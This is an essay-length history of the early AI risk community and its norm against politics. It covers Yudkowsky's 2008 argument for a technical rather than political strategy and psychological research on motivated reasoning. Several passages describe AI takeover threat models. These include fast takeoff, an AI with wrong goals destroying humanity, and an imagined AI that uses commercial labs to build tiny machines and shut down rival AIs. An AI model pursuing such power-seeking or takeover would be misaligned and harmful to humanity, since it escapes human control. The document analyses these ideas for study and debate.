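# Fear of politicization and the norm against politics in the early AI risk community

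## The early AI risk community, 2000 to 2009

The early AI risk community was a small network of writers, researchers and donors, mostly in the United States and Britain. From about 2000, they argued that artificial intelligence more capable than people could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, a danger known as AI risk. Many of them also believed that politics damages thinking. On LessWrong, their main discussion site after 2009, this belief became an informal rule, the no-politics norm, that kept current party politics out of discussion.

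In its first decade the community wrote essays, ran conferences and looked for donors and programmers, but it did not build a political movement. The norm against politics may explain this, but so may the community's very limited money, its unusual theory of how AI would arrive, and some members' fear of a partisan fight. The question of political action came up again in 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, the community's best-known writer, called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs.

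### What they feared, and how fast they expected it

The worry is older than the community. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

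Yudkowsky and others concluded from this that an AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for society to react, an idea known as fast takeoff. Suppose an AI needs a year for its first redesign of itself, and each later redesign takes half as long as the one before. Ten redesigns then fit inside two years, and the last five take about three weeks in total. If instead the easy gains come first, so that every redesign takes a full year, ten redesigns take ten years, and governments, companies and newspapers have time to notice. Nobody in the 2000s could measure which case was more realistic, because no machine could redesign itself in this way.

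Yudkowsky also thought people underestimate the speed of takeoff because they picture intelligence as a scale with a village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He argued that the two are almost side by side on a scale of all possible minds, so an AI that took years to reach the village idiot's level might pass Einstein's almost immediately afterward. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who wrote alongside Yudkowsky, expected a slower, more gradual change, and the two debated the question in a long exchange of blog posts in November and December 2008. Yudkowsky was the community's most influential writer and many around him shared his view, but people never had to believe in a fast takeoff to belong to the community.

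The worry was about an AI's goals as well as its speed, since speed alone would not make AI deadly. An AI pursues whatever goals its design gives it, and great ability does not guarantee that those goals include human welfare. Yudkowsky came to this view gradually, between about 2000 and 2003, after starting out keen to bring about superhuman AI. If takeoff is fast and the goals are slightly wrong, nobody will have a chance to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky warned in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) that humanity may not have a second chance.

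That warning connects the group's worry about AI with its interest in cognitive bias, two subjects that look unrelated from outside. Engineers normally learn from failure, so after a bridge falls down, they build the next one better. People who must avoid even the first failure have to work out the answer in advance, by argument, which makes every ordinary error of reasoning dangerous. This is why the group spent years writing about cognitive bias, and why many of its members treated anything that makes people reason badly, including politics, as a threat to their main work.

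### The organisations and their size

Yudkowsky was twenty and self-taught when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel), who provided its first funding. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology that uses the name the institute took in 2013, dates the founding to 27 July 2000. Until 2006 the institute's tax forms gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders meant to build this AI themselves, so they needed programmers and donors much more than they needed support from voters.

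For several years the institute had few of either. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it found richer supporters. The most important was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who joined its board of advisors in February 2006. That May the institute held the first Singularity Summit, a one-day conference at Stanford University on the future of AI and related technologies, which it repeated every year until 2012.

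The institute's finances are fairly well documented. *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong reader's review of its tax filings, puts the balance at the end of 2004 at about $32,000. In 2007 three men, including Thiel, gave a total of $323,000. The reviewer had no tie to the institute but decided to donate to it while writing the review, so the review's praise deserves less weight than its figures. The best picture of the staff comes from Karnofsky (2011), notes by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell on an interview with the institute in February 2011. The notes list four full-time employees, paid about $36,000 to $80,000, and a handful of researchers and visiting fellows who received room and board and in some cases a small stipend. They put spending at around $500,000 a year and gross receipts for 2009 at $631,794.

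These interview figures were rough, and the tax data are somewhat higher. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page of figures from the institute's filings, shows expenses of $644,669 for 2010. The institute spent $6.5 million in 2024. Besides being small, it depended heavily on a few people. The institute estimated in the interview that Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it received over the previous year.

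| | Founded | Size in the early years | Main work before 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | July 2000 | Four full-time employees in early 2011; receipts of about $630,000 in 2009 | Theory of safe AI, the Singularity Summit, recruitment |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | A director and three salaried researchers | Ethics of human enhancement, global catastrophic risk |
| Overcoming Bias | November 2006 | A group blog with two principal writers | Essays on bias and rationality |
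| LessWrong | February 2009 | 1,636 readers answered a survey in 2013 | Essays and open discussion |

The second organisation, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, was academic. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with money from the writer James Martin and a three-year mandate. Anders Sandberg wrote an insider's history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), as the institute closed. He recalls that in its early years it had three salaried researchers besides the director and took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. Its first large grant came from the European Union and concerned the ethics of human enhancement. AI was among the dangers that most worried the staff, but it was not yet a core part of their research. A 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, where Yudkowsky was among the speakers, treated AI as one topic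 among several. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI then started to outgrow the rest.

The two institutes had different attitudes to the outside world. Sandberg describes an ethos at Oxford of taking important findings to the groups that could use them, including the public and policymakers. The Oxford school that housed the institute also pressed its researchers to show how their work might change policy. This account is a recollection from 2024, and people tend to remember their own institutes as outward-looking. Still, it is a reason not to assume that everyone who worried about AI in the 2000s wanted to keep away from government.

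The blogs connected the two places. The Future of Humanity Institute started Overcoming Bias in November 2006 as a group blog on rationality, with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its principal writers. Yudkowsky posted almost daily on subjects including probability, ethics and quantum mechanics, and readers later called his collected essays the Sequences. In February 2009 he used them as the founding material for LessWrong, where anyone could post, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. The people who gathered around the two sites and tried to reason with fewer errors and biases are called the rationalist community. The community's size in 2009 is uncertain. The 2013 survey suggests a committed readership in the low thousands, but it counted only people who responded, and by then the site had gained readers from Yudkowsky's popular Harry Potter fan fiction, which he began in 2010.

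Nearly all the leading figures had met earlier on the extropians mailing list, a 1990s forum for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. *Timeline of AI safety*, another wiki chronology, describes close ties to transhumanism as characteristic of the whole period from 2000 to 2012. Those ties did not help the community's standing among scientists. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, says that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who had earlier predicted superhuman machines, at the edge of the "visionary fringe" or beyond it. In 2011 the Singularity Institute told Karnofsky that it was trying to publish in academic journals partly to raise its prestige.

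An organisation with four full-time employees has no legislative office, whatever it believes about how politics affects thinking, and a group with a fringe reputation may expect officials not to take it seriously. Its silence towards governments is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the no-politics norm influenced it.

### Three kinds of political activity

The claim that the community "avoided politics" is too vague to check, because "politics" can refer to three activities and a group may do any one of them without the others.

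Public advocacy means addressing the general public so that large numbers of people demand a change in policy or conduct. Rachel Carson did this for pesticides with her 1962 book *Silent Spring*. Readers who had never thought about DDT began to ask why officials were spraying it over towns and farms. An organisation that holds a public conference to find donors and researchers is recruiting rather than advocating, because it does not ask the general public for anything. This difference is easy to miss in the records of the Singularity Institute, which appointed Michael Anissimov "advocacy director" as early as April 2004, because the title alone does not show whether his work was advocacy in Carson's sense.

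Coalition-building with activist movements means joining forces with organisations that already have members and causes. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began this way in 1992, when six organisations agreed on a single demand. They included Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, which had come to the issue in different ways. A coalition gives a small cause people and experience that it could not gather alone. But the cause also takes on its partners' opponents, and the partners sometimes quarrel over whose concerns come first.

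Engagement with legislators covers meetings, testimony, briefings and draft laws. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which a bereaved mother founded in California in 1980, pressed Congress for a national drinking age of 21. In 1984 Congress passed a law that withheld part of federal highway funding from states with a lower age. That campaign had strong public sympathy, but a few specialists can also work quietly with a committee's staff. As a tax-exempt charity, the Singularity Institute was barred from election campaigns, but American law allowed it a limited amount of lobbying.

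### Politicization and partisan polarization

People who worry about an issue "becoming political" may mean either politicization or partisan polarization. Politicization is the process by which an issue becomes a subject of public political dispute, whether or not the parties divide over it. Partisan polarization is a state in which views on the issue follow party membership and the parties move apart.

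Daylight saving time was plainly politicized in the United States, but not polarized. Americans argue about whether to keep changing their clocks, and state legislatures vote on it. In March 2022 the US Senate passed a bill by unanimous consent to make daylight saving time permanent, but the House of Representatives never took it up. Nobody could have guessed an American's position on the question from the party they voted for. It would have been polarized too if one party had made support for permanent daylight saving time a test of loyalty, the other had mocked it, and voters had taken sides to match.

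Politicization and polarization call for different remedies. Any cause that wants a law must accept some politicization, because legislatures make laws. Only some causes become polarized, and a group that fears polarization might recruit allies in both parties, a much less drastic precaution than avoiding legislators altogether.

Members of the early AI risk community have given three independent reasons for staying out of politics, some at the time and some only in hindsight. The best known is that politics damages thinking, which Yudkowsky argued in his 2007 essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer". The second is that politics is the wrong strategy, because if takeoff is fast and safety depends on what a few programmers have worked out beforehand, winning over a majority of the public does not get that work done. The third is that a campaign could turn AI risk into a partisan issue, and perhaps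 half the country would then dismiss the danger because of who was warning about it.

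## The argument against building a political movement, 2006 to 2008

Yudkowsky made the strategic case against mass politics in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), his chapter for a book on global catastrophes edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. The draft is dated 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006), so the argument predates his 2007 essay on politics. It also doesn't depend on that essay, since in the passage on strategy he discusses how campaigns succeed and how AI might develop, without claiming that politics makes people reason badly.

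People in the community treated the chapter as basic reading. When Yudkowsky announced the draft, he called it "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI". Friendly AI was his term for AI whose goals stay beneficial to people even as it improves itself. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, listed the chapter among the core readings for his 2012 series on strategy, *AI Risk and Opportunity*. The institute, now MIRI, also posted a Korean translation, *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*, on its website.

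### Unanimous, majoritarian and local strategies

Yudkowsky sorts plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because a single defector or a small group can make it fail catastrophically. He considers such plans unworkable but notes that people propose them anyway. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the United Nations' member states, but can work even if some refuse. A local strategy needs only enough determination, talent and money in one place to complete a particular task.

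Suppose a thousand laboratories can make a deadly new virus, and governments ban them from doing so. If each laboratory independently has a 99.9 percent chance of obeying, the chance that all thousand obey is only about 37 percent. The ban is a unanimous strategy, which works only if every laboratory complies, so it will probably fail even though almost all of them do.

Developing a vaccine against the same virus is a local strategy, because one successful laboratory can supply the whole world, whatever the other 999 do. If ten teams try and each has a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. Getting people to take the vaccine is a majoritarian strategy. If each infected person would otherwise infect four others, the outbreak shrinks once more than three-quarters of the population is immune, so the campaign can work even if a fifth of the public remains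 unpersuaded.

Yudkowsky's chapter applies the same categories to technology in general. Speeding up a desirable technology is usually a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy, and stopping one tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy.

### What a movement demands

Yudkowsky wrote that a majoritarian strategy sometimes works for people who have decades to spend on it. They have to build a political movement from nothing, turn it into a recognised force in public policy and defeat the factions that oppose it. They also need luck and a public that is already willing to listen, and some of the decisive events will be outside their control. He advised people not to start unless they would give their whole life to the campaign, and added that "just one life devoted won't be enough, either".

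He also warned against judging a political movement's odds from history books, which concentrate on the movements that had an impact and leave out the many that achieved nothing. A reader who knows about the abolition of slavery but not about the failed campaigns will overestimate a new movement's chances.

He thought the local alternative was easier. Raising a hundred million dollars would be hard, he wrote, but still "vastly easier" than forcing through a global political change, which he did not consider impossible. A hundred million dollars was a very large sum for the people he worked with, enough to fund the Singularity Institute for about 155 years at its 2010 rate of spending.

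### The argument in six steps

Yudkowsky did not number his premises, but his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that passes some critical level of ability could destroy humanity on its own if its goals are wrong.
2. Any one of many projects might build such an AI, and nobody can reliably find and stop them all.
3. Preventing unsafe AI by agreement therefore requires a unanimous strategy, which will fail.
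4. If the first AI to pass the critical level is Friendly, it could stop later AIs from doing harm.
5. A single project could therefore protect everyone by building a Friendly AI before anyone else builds an unsafe one.
6. Gathering money and talent for one project is much easier than winning a global political campaign.

The conclusion is that people who worry about AI should put their effort into the technical project. Yudkowsky called the situation in premises 1 and 4 a first-mover effect, because the character of the first AI past the threshold determines what happens to everyone. He did not claim this situation was certain, and he described three others.

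| Can one unfriendly AI destroy humanity? | What can Friendly AIs do? | Strategy that follows |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI cannot do so on its own | A majority of them can protect people from an unfriendly minority | Majoritarian |
| The first AI cannot do so on its own | Even one, working with human institutions, can hold off any number of unfriendly AIs | Local and fairly easy |
| Yes, once it is the first past a critical level | The first past that level can keep hostile AIs from doing harm | Local and very difficult |
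| Yes, whatever Friendly AIs do | None can protect people or stop researchers from building more AIs | Unanimous and hopeless |

He compared the last case to dealing cards from a deck, where whoever keeps dealing eventually turns up the ace of clubs. He thought this case unlikely and the difficult local one the most probable.

### Whether one AI could decide the outcome

Premise 1 rests mainly on the idea that an AI's ability might jump suddenly. Yudkowsky's most precise illustration is an AI that improves itself, with each improvement making others possible. If each one leads on average to 0.9994 more, the chain ends after about 1,667 improvements. If each leads to 1.0006 more, the number made in each round doubles about every 1,156 rounds and keeps growing. A very small change in design could therefore determine whether an AI stalls or keeps improving. The arithmetic is correct, but it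 assumes that this average stays the same from round to round, which nobody could yet check on a real AI.

He also pointed to human evolution. Natural selection put roughly steady pressure on our ancestors, yet their intelligence became much more effective, and humans developed technology while chimpanzees, their close relatives, did not. This shows that a modest difference between minds can have enormous consequences. It is weaker evidence about speed, because humans took many thousands of years to take over the planet.

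Yudkowsky explained how an AI could act on the physical world so quickly by imagining that it solved protein folding and then used commercial laboratories to make tiny machines. He guessed that this might take a week, and he admitted that he had thought up the scenario himself. The premise requires some route too fast for people to intervene, but not this particular one.

Robin Hanson disputed another part of the premise in the 2008 exchange, which the institute later collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He stated this objection most concisely in a 2014 blog post, which the wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes. He found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, but he could not accept a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources races ahead of everyone else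 within weeks. If many projects advance quickly together and copy one another, takeoff may be fast and still leave no single project able to protect the world, in which case premises 4 and 5 fail.

Yudkowsky's chapter contains a partial reply. If one AI solved protein folding three days before its rival and built its tiny machines six hours before, it could then shut the rival down, so even a very close race would have one winner. But the argument holds only if the last step brings overwhelming power almost at once, which Hanson doubted.

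In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel complained that nobody had set the case out clearly. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and still had to reconstruct the argument himself. In his version, an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would "probably" have a fast takeoff, and this would "probably" produce a mind at odds with human values. If each step is 70 percent likely, the two together are only 49 percent likely. Yudkowsky could answer that a 49 percent chance of extinction is reason enough to prepare. In the chapter, he had already defended planning for the worst case by arguing that a bridge that can carry trucks can also carry cars.

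Some readers accepted that one AI might come to control everything and disliked the prospect. In the comments on *singletons rule ok*, a blog post from late 2008, one predicted that a tyrant would eventually seize such a system and that freedom would have little hope of returning. Someone replied that power corrupts humans because of how humans are made and that an AI need not share the flaw, but conceded that trusting the people who set the AI up was not a simple matter. Unlike a vaccine, which most people take by choice, a Friendly AI of this kind would protect everybody whether or not they had agreed to it. The public would have a strong claim to a say in such a project, even if their help was not needed.

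### Whether anyone could enforce a ban

Premise 2 depends on what a person needs to build a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky compared AI with nuclear weapons, where governments can concentrate on controlling plutonium and enriched uranium. Computers, by contrast, were already everywhere, including in wristwatches and dishwashers. He wrote that it was as if cars and ships had been running on lumps of enriched uranium before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. People lacked only the knowledge to build a dangerous AI, and inspectors cannot see knowledge as they can see a centrifuge plant.

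He could imagine rules that effectively controlled the few, enormously expensive supercomputers of the time, but he would not rely on them to prevent AI, because laptops would eventually be as powerful. He declined to campaign for such rules because the benefit was uncertain and AI researchers would fight them desperately. If a proposal somehow got far through the political process, however, he would not spend much effort opposing it, because he did not expect researchers on Friendly AI to need supercomputers.

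His conclusion would be very different if advanced AI needs large, visible amounts of computing power. Suppose only twenty facilities are large enough, and each uses as much electricity as a town. Officials could find all twenty, and a ban would need cooperation from the governments that host them and the few companies that make the chips. This would still be politically hard, but it would be a majoritarian task, because a lone defector with a laptop could not break the agreement. In 2025 MIRI itself published a paper on an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

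Governments might refuse to cooperate even when they can see the facilities. A comment on *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 account of discussing the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. The consensus there was that the United States would not try to prevent advanced AI, since this would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first. That supports Yudkowsky's pessimism about one country acting alone, but it is weaker evidence against a treaty, which is meant to address that fear.

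### Whether the technical project was easier

Premise 6 compares the funding for a project, a hundred million dollars, with the result of a successful campaign, a global political change. A fair comparison would be between the campaign's chance of success and the chance of building a Friendly AI before anyone else builds an unsafe one, which would take much more than raising the money.

His own chapter gives reasons to doubt that the second task was easier. He wrote that somebody would have to get Friendly AI right on the first try, that as of 2006 most AI researchers did not see it as part of their problem, and that no course of study prepared people to work on it. He thought a large grant, from the Gates Foundation for example, might even do harm, because scientists would rewrite their existing proposals to sound relevant. He also recalled the 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth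 College, whose organisers expected ten researchers to make a significant advance towards machine intelligence in two months. The AI field had been making large promises and publicly failing to keep them ever since.

These facts make his pessimism about politics look selective. He warned readers about forgotten political movements, but many ambitious technical projects have also failed and been forgotten. In 2022, the AI risk researcher Katja Grace accused the community of this kind of double standard about ambition.

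Yudkowsky answered that if the first-mover effect is real, somebody has to solve the technical problem however hard it is, because a successful campaign only postpones the day when an AI passes the threshold. He wrote that a danger does not go away just because people can't deal with it, and that if progress on Friendly AI was impossible in 2006, the right response was to change that as quickly as possible. At the start of his career he had considered one other route, also technical, which was to make humans more intelligent. He said he might switch to it if it proved easier and safer.

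The answer justifies doing technical work, but not doing only technical work, because technical and political work need different people. Keeping lobbyists out of politics would not increase the number of mathematicians available for the technical work.

### Delay, and the case of a slow takeoff

A ban that eventually breaks may still be useful. If unsafe AI would arrive in thirty years and a safe design would take forty, a law that delayed unsafe AI by ten years and then collapsed would still give safety researchers the time they needed. Yudkowsky distinguished slowing a technology from stopping it, but he did not work out how much a delay would help the technical project he favoured.

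Some of his reasoning suggests that it would be worth a lot. He argued that faster computers make AI easier to build, because people can substitute raw computing power for understanding, but don't obviously help make AI Friendly. Slower growth in computing power should then help careful researchers relative to careless ones. But he had also raised practical objections to regulating supercomputers, and he held that anyone who proposed to restrict the machines had to show that the benefits outweighed the danger of leaving them to people who ignored the rules.

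Yudkowsky acknowledged that a slow takeoff weakens the argument further. If no early AI can cause a global catastrophe alone, researchers can learn from one another's successes and mistakes. Laws could require them to publish their safety methods, or punish those whose AIs cause harm. Such laws would not prevent every accident, but it might be enough if most AIs were Friendly. He therefore required that his plan allow a switch to making most AIs Friendly if no sharp jump in intelligence occurred. The technical work would be useful with or without such a jump.

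This condition is hard to reconcile with his account of movements. He had written that a majoritarian strategy takes decades, so people who wait to see whether takeoff is slow may start too late. To keep the option open, a few people would have had to start early by getting to know officials and drafting the kind of law he described. Technical research can produce safety methods for such a law to require, but not the political support to pass it.

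Yudkowsky kept to the local strategy for years afterwards. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and he did not expect this to change. He described the institute's mission as "just go do it", and its strategy as finding people who could plot out the theoretical problems and enough money to fund them.

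## The 2007 essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer" and the evidence for its claim

Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and global risk gave a strategic reason to avoid mass politics. Less than six months after drafting the chapter, he gave a psychological reason in *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, an essay of about 500 words that he posted on Overcoming Bias on 18 February 2007. The title adapts a line from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, "Fear is the mind-killer." The essay doesn't discuss AI risk and mentions AI only as the source of a bad textbook example.

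### What the essay argues

Yudkowsky opened by claiming that people "go funny in the head" when they talk about politics, and he blamed evolution. He argued that politics affected who got mates, wealth and allies in the environment where humans evolved, and that losing could mean death. Someone who argues about the minimum wage today risks very little, but responds with instincts formed in that environment. He called these reasons obvious and cited no research for them.

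He wrote that when people argue under the influence of these instincts, "arguments are soldiers." Once people know which side they are on, they feel they must support every argument for it and attack every argument against it, because anything else would be like stabbing their own soldiers in the back. Suppose an accountant who favours a higher minimum wage learns that a study supporting her view left out all the restaurants that had closed. She would correct that kind of error in a client's books, but in a political argument she may defend the study, even though her case could rest on other, better studies.

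Yudkowsky's main example was a puzzle about Richard Nixon that AI teachers often use to illustrate nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Students must decide whether Nixon was a pacifist, given that Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and he was both. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would choose an example that distracts readers from the logic and might make Republicans feel unwelcome in the field. He guessed that whoever wrote it couldn't resist a dig at the other side.

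The insult is mild, since most people who aren't Republicans aren't pacifists either, but an example can distract readers without offending them. A teacher could present the same logic without politics by asking whether a family-run restaurant is open on Sunday, given that restaurants usually open on Sundays and family businesses usually don't.

He advised writers making a point about science or rationality to avoid examples from current politics if they could. If the point was inherently political, they should write about Louis XVI during the French Revolution. Writers whose topic really was the attempts to ban evolution from school curricula could discuss them, but shouldn't blame the whole Republican Party, because some readers might be Republicans who saw the campaigners as a few rogues.

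Yudkowsky also limited his advice. He wrote, "I'm not saying that I think we should be apolitical," and he did not ask writers to follow Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The original sentence referred to Overcoming Bias instead of "we", so he had that one blog in mind. He called politics "an important domain to which we should individually apply our rationality". Readers later turned this advice about examples into a broader rule for LessWrong.

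### The posts around it

Yudkowsky had introduced Blue and Green, his names for rival political camps, in "A Fable of Science and Politics" in December 2006. He took the names from the chariot-racing factions of Byzantium, whose supporters killed one another in riots. In the fable, people have lived underground for so long that nobody remembers the sky, which the Blues believe is blue and the Greens believe is green. Yudkowsky wrote several endings, and in each a different traveller finds a way to the surface and sees that the sky is blue. Some think first about what the discovery means for their faction, while the last sets out to explore the new world. The fable shows how people can treat a belief about a factual question as a sign of which group they belong to, even when a single glance could answer the question.

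"Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided", from 3 March 2007, explains why treating arguments as soldiers leads people to wrong conclusions about policy. On a question of fact, such as whether living things evolved, Yudkowsky expected most good evidence to support one side, because only one answer is true. But a policy has many effects, and there is no reason for them to be all good or all bad. He expected Hanson's proposal to let special shops sell products that regulators had banned to lead to the deaths of some customers who did nothing to deserve it. He held that this real harm did not settle whether the proposal was a good idea.

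Some readers took his prediction as support for regulation. He replied on 15 March in "Blue or Green on Regulation?" that he had only guessed at what would happen and had not recommended any policy. A person can expect deregulation to kill some customers and still favour it. The post describes how listeners mistakenly infer a speaker's side from a factual statement.

LessWrong later collected these essays and others into a series. The wiki page for the series, LessWrong's *Politics Is The Mind-Killer*, describes it as covering the ways politics damages people's sanity, including by making it harder for them to change their minds.

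### Three claims, and what follows from them

People have used the essay to support three different claims:

- People reason worse about politics than about other subjects.
- Politics is a bad subject for learning or teaching how to reason.
- A group that cares about good reasoning should stay out of political action.

Yudkowsky argued that people reason badly about politics, and that this makes politics a poor subject for teaching. He did not mention lobbying, campaigns or elections, and he did not argue that groups should stay out of political action. The closest he came to arguing this was the word "individually" in his remark about applying rationality to politics, which a reader could take as a hint that groups should hold back.

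The advice against political action also doesn't follow from the claims Yudkowsky did defend. Student pilots first learn to land in clear weather because a beginner in fog cannot see what went wrong, but that doesn't mean an airline should cancel every flight on a foggy day.

An argument from the psychology to a policy of staying out of politics needs at least two more premises. Political work must harm the group's thinking about its main subject, and the harm must outweigh whatever the work could achieve. Suppose a group of forty researchers sends two members to brief legislators. Those two may become partisan, but the other thirty-eight can carry on as before if they judge their colleagues' claims on the evidence. The risk is greater if the whole group starts to defend whatever the two have said in public. Yudkowsky's essay gives no way to tell which would happen.

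The psychological claim can even support political involvement. If most people reason badly about politics, legislators will probably write bad laws about a dangerous technology unless some careful people take part.

### What psychologists had found by 2007

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether you welcome its conclusion instead of by its quality. Psychologists had studied it for decades before the essay, and not only in politics. In 1954 Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril showed students a film of a rough football game between Dartmouth and Princeton. The Princeton students counted more than twice as many fouls by Dartmouth players as the Dartmouth students did. The students were sports fans, like the Blues and Greens of Byzantium, and loyalty to a team was enough to change what they saw.

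Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper ran the classic political experiment in 1979. They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it, and gave each student two invented studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they don't. The two studies used different designs, and the researchers varied which design came with which result. Students on both sides thought the study they agreed with was better conducted. After reading the same mixed evidence, they also said their views had become more extreme.

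For a 2006 paper on gun control and affirmative action, Charles Taber and Milton Lodge asked students to be even-handed, then had them rate arguments and choose which ones to read. The students rated arguments for their own side as stronger and spent more time on opposing arguments, largely to find faults in them. When they could choose, they tended to pick sources they expected to agree with. The bias was greatest among students who knew the most about politics. *From political to democratic sophistication* (2025), a review of research on political knowledge, still cites this work as evidence that politically sophisticated people are especially prone to motivated reasoning.

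Yudkowsky knew this research, although he did not cite it in the essay. He had described an earlier version of Taber and Lodge's paper in 2006, in a second chapter for the Bostrom and Ćirković book. In April 2007 he cited their work again in a post called "Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People", to warn that clever people who learn about biases, as his readers were doing, gain new ways to dismiss arguments they dislike.

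### A skin cream and a gun law

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) reports the most famous test of that warning, an experiment run in spring 2013 with 1,111 American adults. The researchers first measured each person's numeracy, meaning the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Then they gave everyone a small table of invented results and asked what it showed.

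Some people saw a table of results from a trial of a new cream for skin rashes. The table has since become a classroom exercise, and the teaching page *Conditional probability experiment* reproduces it with the totals. The version here adds a last column with the percentages, which a reader otherwise has to work out.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
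| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

The correct method is to compare the percentage of patients who got better with and without the cream. That percentage was lower among patients who used the cream, so the trial suggests that it makes rashes worse. Most people's first impression is that the cream works. Many see that 223 users got better and 75 did not, but they ignore the patients who recovered without the cream. Others see that 223 users got better compared with 107 non-users, but more than twice as many people used the cream as went without it.

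Other people saw the same four numbers presented as the results of a study comparing cities that had banned citizens from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. In one version, crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban and fell in 75, while in the cities without a ban it rose in 107 and fell in 21. The cities with a ban did better, because crime rose in 74.8 percent of them and in 83.6 percent of the others, but someone reading the numbers quickly could conclude that bans increase crime. The researchers also used versions of both problems with the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer.

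The problem was hard whatever the topic, and 59 percent of all participants got it wrong. When it was about skin cream, three-quarters of the most numerate tenth or so answered correctly, and people's politics made no meaningful difference. When it was about a gun law, only 57 percent of the most numerate group answered correctly, and the errors followed party lines. Kahan and colleagues estimated that highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their side than when it didn't, compared with 25 points for less numerate partisans.

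Kahan and colleagues suggested that this happens because people are more likely to check their first impression when they dislike it. Suppose a highly numerate liberal and a highly numerate conservative both see the version in which bans seem at first to increase crime. The liberal dislikes that conclusion, works out the percentages and finds that it is wrong, while the conservative likes it and doesn't check. With the headings swapped, the conservative checks and the liberal doesn't. Less numerate people often get the answer wrong even when they dislike their first impression, because they can't do the calculation. On this account, skill with numbers makes people better at defending their side without making them more accurate overall.

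The researchers thought people could have a sensible reason for this bias. One person's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on the law, but that person may lose friends or a job over it, so it can be in their interest to believe what their friends believe. The researchers also thought that the conditions for such bias are rare. For example, Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, though that is also a factual question about a danger. If this is right, political bias depends on whether an issue has become a symbol of group loyalty, and many policy questions never become one.

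### Attempts to repeat the result

Other psychologists have mostly failed to find the extra bias among numerate people. Ballarini and Sloman reported one failure in 2017, and the Cultural Cognition Project (2017) published a guest post on Kahan's website that questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters argued that the effect might appear only in large samples that represent ordinary Americans. An Australian team reproduced the effect, but in 2021 a preregistered study by Persson and colleagues with 3,000 participants found no such general effect.

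Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, answered the objection about samples by recruiting 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, which one of the original researchers had already confirmed was suitable. They used the same numbers as Kahan and colleagues but gave each person one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

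People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the right answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, the effect of politics seemed larger for less numerate people. They did 19 points better when the right answer suited their politics, compared with about 2 points for more numerate people, although that difference could be due to chance.

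This is strong evidence that people are biased towards their own side, and that skill with numbers doesn't make the bias worse. Readers of Overcoming Bias therefore had less reason than the 2013 result suggested to fear that such skill made them more biased. But they had no reason to think it protected them, because across the five topics numeracy did not shrink the gap.

Some studies have found no political bias. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022) reports that 1,114 Democrats and Republicans were about equally good at interpreting data tables on masks, lockdowns, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine, whichever result the tables showed. These topics bitterly divided the two parties, so the finding is evidence against the view that a partisan topic is always enough to distort people's reasoning.

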